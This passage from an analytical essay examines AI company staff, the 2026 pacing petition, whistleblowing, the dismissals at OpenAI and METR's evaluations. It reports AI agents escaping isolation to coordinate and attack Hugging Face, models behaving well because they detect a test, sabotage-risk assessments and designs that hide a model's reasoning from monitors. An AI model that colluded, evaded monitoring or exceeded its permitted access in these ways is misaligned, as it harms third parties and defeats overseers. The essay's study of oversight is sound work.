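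A licence is useful only if the profession can say what good practice is. Some people object to licensing because they see AI development as more of an art than a science. Sharma replies that medicine involves a lot of judgement too, and that its standards began as crude rules against the worst conduct. That is a good reply for routine matters such as documenting a dataset, but it is less convincing for the most capable models, because companies and evaluators agree that nobody yet knows how to establish that a model is safe. A licensing board would consist of AI engineers, so it would provide peer oversight, with the risk of leniency that Janet Smith found in the General Medical Council.

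Mittelstadt also supports licensing, starting with people who build high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police. But he warns against treating every problem as the fault of an unethical individual, because the employer decides what to build.

### Scarce skills and easy exits

AI researchers get their power from the labour market. Few people can train a frontier model, and companies compete for them. California, where most of these companies are based, won't enforce a contract that stops an employee from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Jan Leike all held senior positions at OpenAI, and by 2026 each worked at a different rival.

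Researchers can use this power to influence what their employers do. In 2018, after its staff protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. But organisers of another protest at Google later said the company had retaliated against them.

Threatening to leave gives researchers only limited leverage. Only a handful of companies can afford the computers needed for frontier research, as Sharma points out, so a researcher who leaves one in protest has to join another to keep doing the same work. The first company also loses a critic. And researchers' skills may not stay scarce. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If AI takes over much of the research as well, companies will have less to fear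 from a walkout.

### Shared habits without a shared code

AI researchers have norms, though no official body enforces them. They compare models on public benchmarks, often release their code, and submit papers to peer review. These habits came from academic computer science, where the aim is usually to show that a method works well on average.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that such habits don't suit safety research. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time would score very well on most benchmarks, but a safety researcher needs to know what happened the other 0.1% of the time. A capable model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Navaie therefore wants safety researchers to look for the worst case and to have an independent team try to break any major result.

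As a pilot for a larger study, he checked ten alignment papers for five good practices.

| Practice | Papers (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risks or limitations | 9 |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Discloses enough for others to check | 1 |
| Reports results completely | 1 |
| Cites an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim | 0 |

The four papers that reported worst-case results were all about attacking models or making them robust, so worst-case behavior was their topic. None of the papers on training methods or the inner workings of models reported any.

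Ten papers is a very small sample, and Navaie did all the coding himself. The last row is also a harsher test than it looks, because other teams usually replicate a paper after it comes out, too late for the paper to cite them. Still, an outside audit could have been done before publication. The researchers were much more willing to admit the limits of their work than to have someone else test it.

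The AI safety community has its own culture, which Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues describe in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). It grew out of overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), the long-term future and the risk of human extinction. Its members meet on web forums, get career advice from the same organisations, forecast AI progress and compete for research prizes. They work in companies, universities and government, and their moral convictions are closely tied to their views about how AI will develop.

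This community does some of what a profession does. It trains newcomers and gives them a purpose beyond their employer's profits. So an outside evaluator and the researcher being evaluated may have learned from the same people. That should help them trust each other, but they may also share blind spots, and someone who doubts the community's assumptions may struggle to be heard.

### When OpenAI's staff overruled its board

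On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board was the closest thing OpenAI had to an independent overseer: it ran the nonprofit that controlled the company and had a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors.

About 95% of OpenAI's staff, more than 700 people, signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and bring Altman back. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Sutskever, a board member who had supported the dismissal, signed too. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and all but one of the directors responsible for it left the board.

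The letter doesn't show that the staff opposed safety oversight. The board had explained very little and had not said it was acting for safety reasons. Many employees believed the company was about to collapse. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The episode does show how much power the staff had. A nuclear regulator can close a reactor, but OpenAI's staff had more power than the board overseeing them, and they used it within days by threatening to resign. A board that wants to restrain an AI company therefore has to persuade its researchers or find a way to keep the company running without them.

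### What the 2026 petition asked for

Staff at several AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. The petition warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. It asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

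The petition asked for a way to slow down later. Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the petition did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of names that day in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026). The list had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

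Many signers were very senior. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Google's head of AI safety also signed. Sutskever signed both this petition and the 2023 letter. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the petition.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Anthropic said its own research on self-improving AI pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely, Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

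| | November 2023 letter | July 2026 petition |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | OpenAI's board | The US government |
| Demand | Directors resign and Altman returns | Tools to slow the whole industry if necessary |
| Threat | Staff leave for Microsoft | None |
| Share of OpenAI's staff who signed | About 95% | About 3% on the first day |

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the last figure from a comparison of signatures with LinkedIn headcounts. The same comparison gave 9.8% for Anthropic and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI grew from about 770 people to over 10,000, many of whom don't do research. Everyone's job had seemed at risk in 2023, while many employees in 2026 may not have seen the petition before it came out. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI's staff cared thirty times as much about Altman as about the pace of AI.

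A more important difference for outside oversight is that the petition concerns the speed of the whole industry, and its signers didn't offer to let inspectors read their training records, test their models or publish their mistakes. A researcher could sign it and still refuse an evaluator's request without contradicting themselves.

### Why can't one company slow down alone?

The petition gives competition as the explanation. Axios compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and each outcome has an invented score.

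| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A does better by racing (4 instead of 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (1 instead of 0). B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

A government could change this by fining a company that races. A fine of 2 reduces the value of racing from 4 to 2 if the other company slows down, and from 1 to −1 if it races, so both companies do better by slowing down. If inspectors catch a racing company only with probability *p*, though, its expected fine is 2*p*. Racing against a company that slows down is then worth 4 − 2*p*, while slowing down is worth 3, so the fine deters racing only when *p* is above one half. The same condition applies if the other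 company races.

A pacing agreement would need good inspectors, though the petition doesn't mention them. Outsiders would have to see how much computing power each company used and for what purpose. Researchers who want such an agreement have a reason to accept this kind of inspection if their rivals accept it too. They might still object to outsiders judging the quality of their safety work.

### Alarm or strategy?

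Many signers were probably frightened. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Jacob Coxon, who signed while at Anthropic, resigned that September and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. He said executives expressed more fear in private than to the press. Resigning from Anthropic is much stronger evidence of sincerity than signing, though only a few people did it. The anonymous signers got no public credit.

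Others were less sure that pacing was a good idea. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought it would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI worried that the new tools of government might become excessive, and Schulman wanted the companies to start designing a mechanism voluntarily. Mowshowitz, who supports the petition, thinks its careful wording allowed people with such different views to sign. Because their views differ, the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would support a particular law.

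Company leaders also had strategic reasons to support the petition. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so it wasn't simply a staff revolt. A request for future tools requires nothing of a company today and makes it look responsible. When Amodei published an essay in September calling for a slower pace, critics similarly said the rules he wanted would protect Anthropic's lead and hold back smaller competitors. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* was sceptical for another reason, arguing that the time to ask for government intervention was before the companies had staked billions of dollars on the race.

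A company can be sincere about a danger and still prefer rules that suit it, so it helps to look at what it accepts before its rivals have to do the same. Amodei's essay also called for permanent evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators access like that of employees. Those promises are a bigger commitment than the petition because they apply to the companies' own work.

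Other leaders have proposed forms of peer oversight. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Elon Musk wanted competitors to examine one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Both ideas resemble the way American nuclear companies inspect one another, although AI companies have more secrets to protect from their competitors.

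### The case against a coordinated slowdown

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News in September that the United States should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else". He also said Nvidia would never ship an unsafe product, according to the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. In August he had said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reported that by September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. A slowdown could cost Nvidia a great deal because it sells chips to companies in the AI race, but that doesn't make his argument about competition with China wrong.

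Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in more detail that each company already had good reasons to slow down when safety required it, according to Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. Customers won't use an agent that ignores their instructions, and a company may have to pay for the harm its models cause. If he is right, the table above is wrong, because a company that races ahead with an unsafe model loses money.

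This argument works best for harms that customers notice. Sharma points out that a city may commission a bridge, but its citizens suffer if the bridge collapses. Similarly, a customer may be happy with a model that helps someone else attack a hospital's computers. The threat of a lawsuit won't help much either if the damage is larger than the company could pay.

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown but supported outside evaluators. He called using them "industry best practice" and wanted more of them, with more varied backgrounds. The petition, which dozens of his employees had signed, asked for tools to slow down and didn't mention evaluators. People's views on the pace of AI don't reliably indicate whether they would let an outsider inspect their work.

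### What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys cover a wider group than the staff of a few companies, but their questions have mostly been about safety research and regulation in general. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, with a 17% response rate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those contacted. In both surveys, roughly 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. Most respondents to the earlier survey also wanted institutions to review work for possible harms before publishing it, which is a check by insiders.

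*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. It covered government action only in relation to AI that might have subjective experiences.

| Should governments regulate such AI now? | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 41% | 40% |
| Public | 66% | not given here |

Most of the researchers (66%) opposed an outright ban, but 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems. Much like the petition's signers, many apparently wanted the government to be able to act later. They might have answered differently about AI that is dangerous but feels nothing.

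Fewer than one in five of the researchers contacted for the two larger surveys replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI's effects on society. Many respondents also worked at universities, where a slowdown would not threaten their employer's share price. Researchers could ask staff at frontier companies more directly whether they would let an outside evaluator read their training records, and whether they would let the evaluator publish the findings.

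## Can staff at AI companies raise safety concerns and be heard?

Staff at an AI company work with its models every day and often notice a problem before outside evaluators, who may spend only a few months with the company. How staff respond depends partly on what has happened to colleagues who spoke up.

There is little direct evidence on whether staff at AI companies can raise safety concerns and be heard. Tarrant and colleagues observed who challenged whom among intensive care staff at work, but there is little similar independent fieldwork inside frontier AI developers. Barkett and colleagues point out that disasters such as Challenger left exhaustive records, while organisations that haven't had a disaster keep theirs private. The public relies mostly on resignation statements, leaks and companies' own policies. People who resign in protest are probably unhappier than those who stay,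 and policies describe how managers would like the company to work.

Most of the public record concerns OpenAI, but that doesn't mean its staff find it harder to raise concerns than staff at other companies. A company may have no public complaints because it listens to its staff or because it has frightened them into silence.

### The departures of 2024

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company. The team worked on preventing disasters from future AI systems. OpenAI disbanded it and said it was redistributing the work across the company. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* quotes Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied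 that they weren't sure when future models would be safe enough to release, and that they would accept delays.

Outsiders can't easily check a complaint about culture, but OpenAI had publicly promised to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. In its *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), Senator Schatz's office asked whether the company still planned to honour this promise. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the Superalignment team never got the computing power it had been promised.

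OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, lost two leaders in less than a year. The company moved the first to other work in July 2024. His successor stepped down the following spring and became an intern on a team building healthcare applications. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change. It told Obsolete that it had put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms.

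Staff can't report that their company has broken a promise if they don't know what it promised. One former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so divided between teams that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

People who left OpenAI weren't necessarily free to speak either. Until May 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists published the terms, Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then released former staff from the agreements. The silence of people who left earlier is therefore poor evidence that they had no concerns.

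In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes its claim that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signers asked companies to support open criticism and wanted protection for staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

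That last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other processes have failed. Without it, managers can keep a concern inside the company by never finishing their review of it. The letter also explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet illegal.

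### What the companies promise in writing

Safety frameworks make it possible to compare AI companies, including those with fewer public disputes. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. A framework got 0% if it didn't mention a practice, 25% if it described the practice partially with few details, and 75% or more if it described it in detail. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may". One researcher initially assessed the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

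Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture, meaning the habits that make staff notice and think about risk. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, because its framework described safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs.

A separate criterion covered speaking up:

| Company | Score | What its framework said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Staff can report breaches anonymously, with protection from retaliation and a route to the board |
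| G42 | 90% | Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company will respond promptly |
| Microsoft | 75% | Existing channels offer anonymity and protection from retaliation |
| xAI | 75% | The company protects whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats |
| OpenAI | 25% | The company has a whistleblower policy, but the framework doesn't promise not to retaliate |

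The other seven companies include Google DeepMind and Meta, and nearly all of the seven scored 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues put eight companies in this lowest group, but that can't be right if OpenAI scored 25%. Anthropic also promised not to use contracts that would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Anthropic's scores are for the May 2025 version of its framework, which it has since replaced.

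The scores cover only what companies wrote, and some points were easy to earn. On risk culture, xAI got 50% for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI, and Anthropic got the same for compulsory training in information security. Companies can also break their written commitments. In its framework, xAI promised to share the results of safety tests, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them.

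A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a company is more careful. Stelling and colleagues suggest that firms further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. This might apply to G42, an Emirati company. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework.

OpenAI's framework promised little, but its staff criticised the company openly. Mowshowitz quotes a public post by Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed him on 1 October 2026.

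### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, lost their jobs on the same day. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text to check for misbehaviour. In 2025 Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve researchers' ability to do this. In the summer of 2026 they worried that new designs would let models reason for longer without writing the steps down. Balesni helped draft a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and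 that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He told colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. A vice president, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

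The researchers have described what OpenAI told them and why they think it was unfair:

| | Reason given by OpenAI, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked to lose her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

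Korbak said he got no details and nothing in writing. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Balesni called the official reason a pretext and said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

OpenAI said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reprinted by The Indian Express (2026), it referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.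 She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email in itself.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or whether it caused any harm. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private. Employers often have legal reasons to do so, and a detailed explanation might reveal the secret OpenAI was trying to protect. But without those details, outsiders can't check OpenAI's account.

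### Was it retaliation?

The timing makes retaliation plausible. The three had campaigned for more outside access and for limits on a kind of model that OpenAI might want to build. There was also a precedent in April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also claims he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* warns that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

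OpenAI's explanation is plausible too. Information about a secret design had apparently reached a journalist, so any company would have investigated. Disappearing messages are a common security precaution, as Korbak pointed out, but they also delete evidence that could show whether someone leaked. OpenAI had tolerated Korbak's public criticism, and it said it agreed with the recommendations the three made after their dismissal. However, the three mostly recommended that OpenAI keep promises it had already made, so agreeing committed it to little that was new.

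OpenAI may also have made an honest mistake. Balesni said that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Safety researchers who work with outsiders need to know secrets and talk to people who shouldn't learn them. Anyone looking for a leak would suspect them early, even if nobody wanted to punish them for their views.

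The public facts don't show which explanation is right. An independent investigator could read OpenAI's evidence in confidence and report whether the company applied its policies fairly. The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which could commission such a review.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other staff from speaking. An employee deciding whether to tell METR about a problem has to guess what got Korbak fired, and the cautious guess is that talking to METR did. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would be too frightened to tell auditors "what's really going on". These reports are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of the colleagues themselves. Mowshowitz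 noticed that OpenAI's current staff hadn't commented, which might be because they were afraid, knew too little or sided with the company.

The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Whichever explanation is right, clear rules would let staff know what they could safely say and make it easier for the company to justify dismissing someone who broke them.

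A clear rule could still prevent the most important conversations. When Anthropic gave METR access that October, it told staff to share information except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it thought had a high risk of leaking. Designs that hide a model's reasoning fall under architecture, so an Anthropic employee with Balesni's worry would know what the rule barred but couldn't describe the problem in detail without breaking it. The employee would need another way to raise the concern, such as telling a government official who has a duty to keep it secret.

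### What does California's law protect?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

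Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees a good deal because the employer holds most of the records.

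METR is a private organisation and isn't on the list of recipients, so SB 53 doesn't appear to protect Korbak's conversations with METR. The law might cover warnings he gave his managers if they concerned a serious enough danger. An embedded evaluator depends on staff speaking frankly, but the law gives them more protection when they call the attorney general than when they answer the evaluator's questions.

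The law also leaves out many people who might notice a problem, such as contractors and engineers who don't work on safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the law, said that protecting contractors and other outsiders may make companies more accountable, but that developers may have to set up more reporting channels and legal arrangements for them. The report also noted that American law generally protects whistleblowers in government better than those in private companies, which build most frontier models.

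It isn't clear how many staff at AI companies know about their reporting channels, let alone trust them. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary, without names, of the reports received under SB 53. A low number could mean that staff had little to report or were afraid to speak up, so it would help to also ask employees whether they know where to take a concern and whether they would expect to keep their jobs if they raised one.

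The experience of whistleblowers elsewhere gives staff at AI companies reason to hesitate before raising concerns. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowing harmed people's careers in 43–57% of cases, and that four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40–80% of cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously, but the true share may be higher because cases with a named whistleblower are easier to find and study.

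Whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent, external people over time. This suggests that a company can reduce leaks by dealing with concerns while they are still internal. If it makes its internal channels look dangerous or useless, some employees will keep quiet and others may go straight to a journalist.

### Are AI companies drifting?

Fear isn't the only reason that concerns go unheard. At NASA, Vaughan found, most people had come to regard damaged seals as normal, so for years there was little dissent to suppress. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift, through four mechanisms:

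- **Production pressure:** competition makes safety work look like a delay, so people who urge caution have to prove that a release is dangerous.
- **False assurance:** each model that a company releases without a disaster makes the next release seem safer, even if the new model is much more capable.
- **Structural secrecy:** safety teams, product teams and executives have different information, so a warning may never reach the person who makes the decision.
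- **Weak independent oversight:** the companies write and apply most of the standards that are supposed to restrain them.

Their evidence is largely an analogy with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. They chose organisations that had failed, so their cases can't show how many others faced the same pressures and avoided disaster. They accept that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers may resign because standards are slipping or because they disagree about priorities. A company may weaken a rule because it has become complacent or because the rule was badly designed.

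One proposed way to tell drift from learning is to collect every version of the companies' safety frameworks and compare the dates of changes with events. Learning would lead companies to change their rules when new safety evidence appears, while drift would lead them to loosen the rules when a competitor gets ahead.

Stelling and colleagues describe two changes that show how this might work. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific limits on what a model could do. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattack skills, and the final framework, published in August, left the limits out. xAI gave no clear justification for the changes between versions. This looks like drift, though xAI might have concluded that the limits were too low. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, but it published long explanations for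 the change. These let outsiders judge its reasons but don't rule out competitive pressure, because a drifting company can also explain itself at length.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers are more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing were, but doubt that awareness is enough. They recommend that companies record each safety objection, answer it in writing and send it to someone outside the chain of managers who want to release the product. Such a rule might have helped the Thiokol engineers, who argued against the launch to their own managers and to NASA's. Both groups of managers were under pressure to launch, and four of the most senior officials responsible for the flight never heard about the objections.

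### Permission to speak and power to stop

Companies often respond to this kind of criticism by promising a better safety culture. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as "an operating system to be installed". Culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, so a training course or a new slogan may change little. They mention that a senior executive at Meta named her conference room "Only Good News". Frances Haugen, a former employee, later testified that Meta had ignored its own researchers' findings that Instagram harmed teenage girls' mental health. That case involved a social network, not a frontier AI model, but it shows that a company can pay people to look for problems and still not act on what they find.

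Appointing an official critic may also achieve little. In experiments, people assigned to argue against a group's decision had limited effect if the others thought they were only playing a part. Kroll and colleagues say a real critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Before their dismissal, Korbak and Balesni had access to information and could put their views to senior people. They now say they lacked protection. Outsiders can't easily tell how much influence they had.

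Staff may be allowed to object to something without being able to stop it. According to Kroll and colleagues, their ability to stop it depends on whether the organisation has agreed in advance to treat certain concerns as decisive. One example is the "error budget" used by engineers who keep websites running at large technology companies. Suppose a company decides that a service may be unavailable for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If failures use up the 43 minutes, the team delays new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can often overrule the delay, but they have to account for the decision afterwards.

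Under this arrangement, a junior engineer doesn't have to persuade a vice president that a launch is risky, because the vice president agreed to the limit before anyone knew which launch it would delay. Before training a model, an AI company could similarly decide which test results would stop a release and who would have to sign an exception. Staff who found such a result would only need to report it.

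The method works for websites partly because anyone can measure downtime and outages quickly cost the company money. Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google, think outside pressure such as regulation may be necessary where safety conflicts with a company's interests. Measurement may be the harder problem for AI. Balesni could argue that a new design would make a model's reasoning harder to read, but a company can't put that in a budget until researchers agree on how much hidden reasoning to allow.

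## How have AI companies received outside evaluators?

Some people thought METR was an auditor. An early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explained that METR had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Whether it took on that role would depend partly on whether governments required access and companies wanted to give it. By October 2026, six METR staff had office space and company laptops at Anthropic.

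By then, AI companies had let outsiders see far more of their work than before, but they had given up much less control over what those outsiders could tell the public.

### From finished models to internal records

An evaluator who receives only a finished model can test how it behaves, but can't tell how the company trained it or whether staff have already seen it misbehave. METR began to get some of this information in 2025. When it tested GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, though it still had to trust OpenAI to answer accurately.

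That October, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly works against the people using it. METR read the unredacted report and Anthropic's internal review of it, and interviewed staff. It agreed with the company's assessment. It also thought the redactions in the public version were justified on balance, which gave readers an outside opinion on cuts they couldn't check themselves.

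In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and thought it generally presented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was more critical. It found that Anthropic's argument about the risk of a catastrophe if its models automated AI research did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and shown it a draft internal review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR expected the company to change the public report. An evaluator can evidently have some influence without formal power, at least when the dispute is about a document and not about whether to release a model.

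METR also ran a pilot with four companies early in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the companies had no right to approve the report, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit some reports for approval. But any company could leave the pilot silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. If a company had left because its results looked bad, the report would have covered only the remaining companies, and readers might have concluded that the industry was safer than it was. METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

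Other evaluators have had little time to test models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and then got only four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

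### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI let METR investigate the behavior of AI agents, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises, instead of the two originally planned. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they questioned how it had compiled the data and whether the data was complete. It shared more each time, and METR believed this made the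 final report much stronger.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own computers. It excluded the company's investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. METR could therefore explain how the agents had behaved, but could not assess whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings or was now fixing the right problems.

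METR could describe the general terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public report. METR paraphrased some of the rest. The public report states on its first page that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

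In a footnote, METR admitted that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but it stood by its conclusions. Few overseers are this candid. Dependence on invitations can lead to capture, because investigators who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful about what they find.

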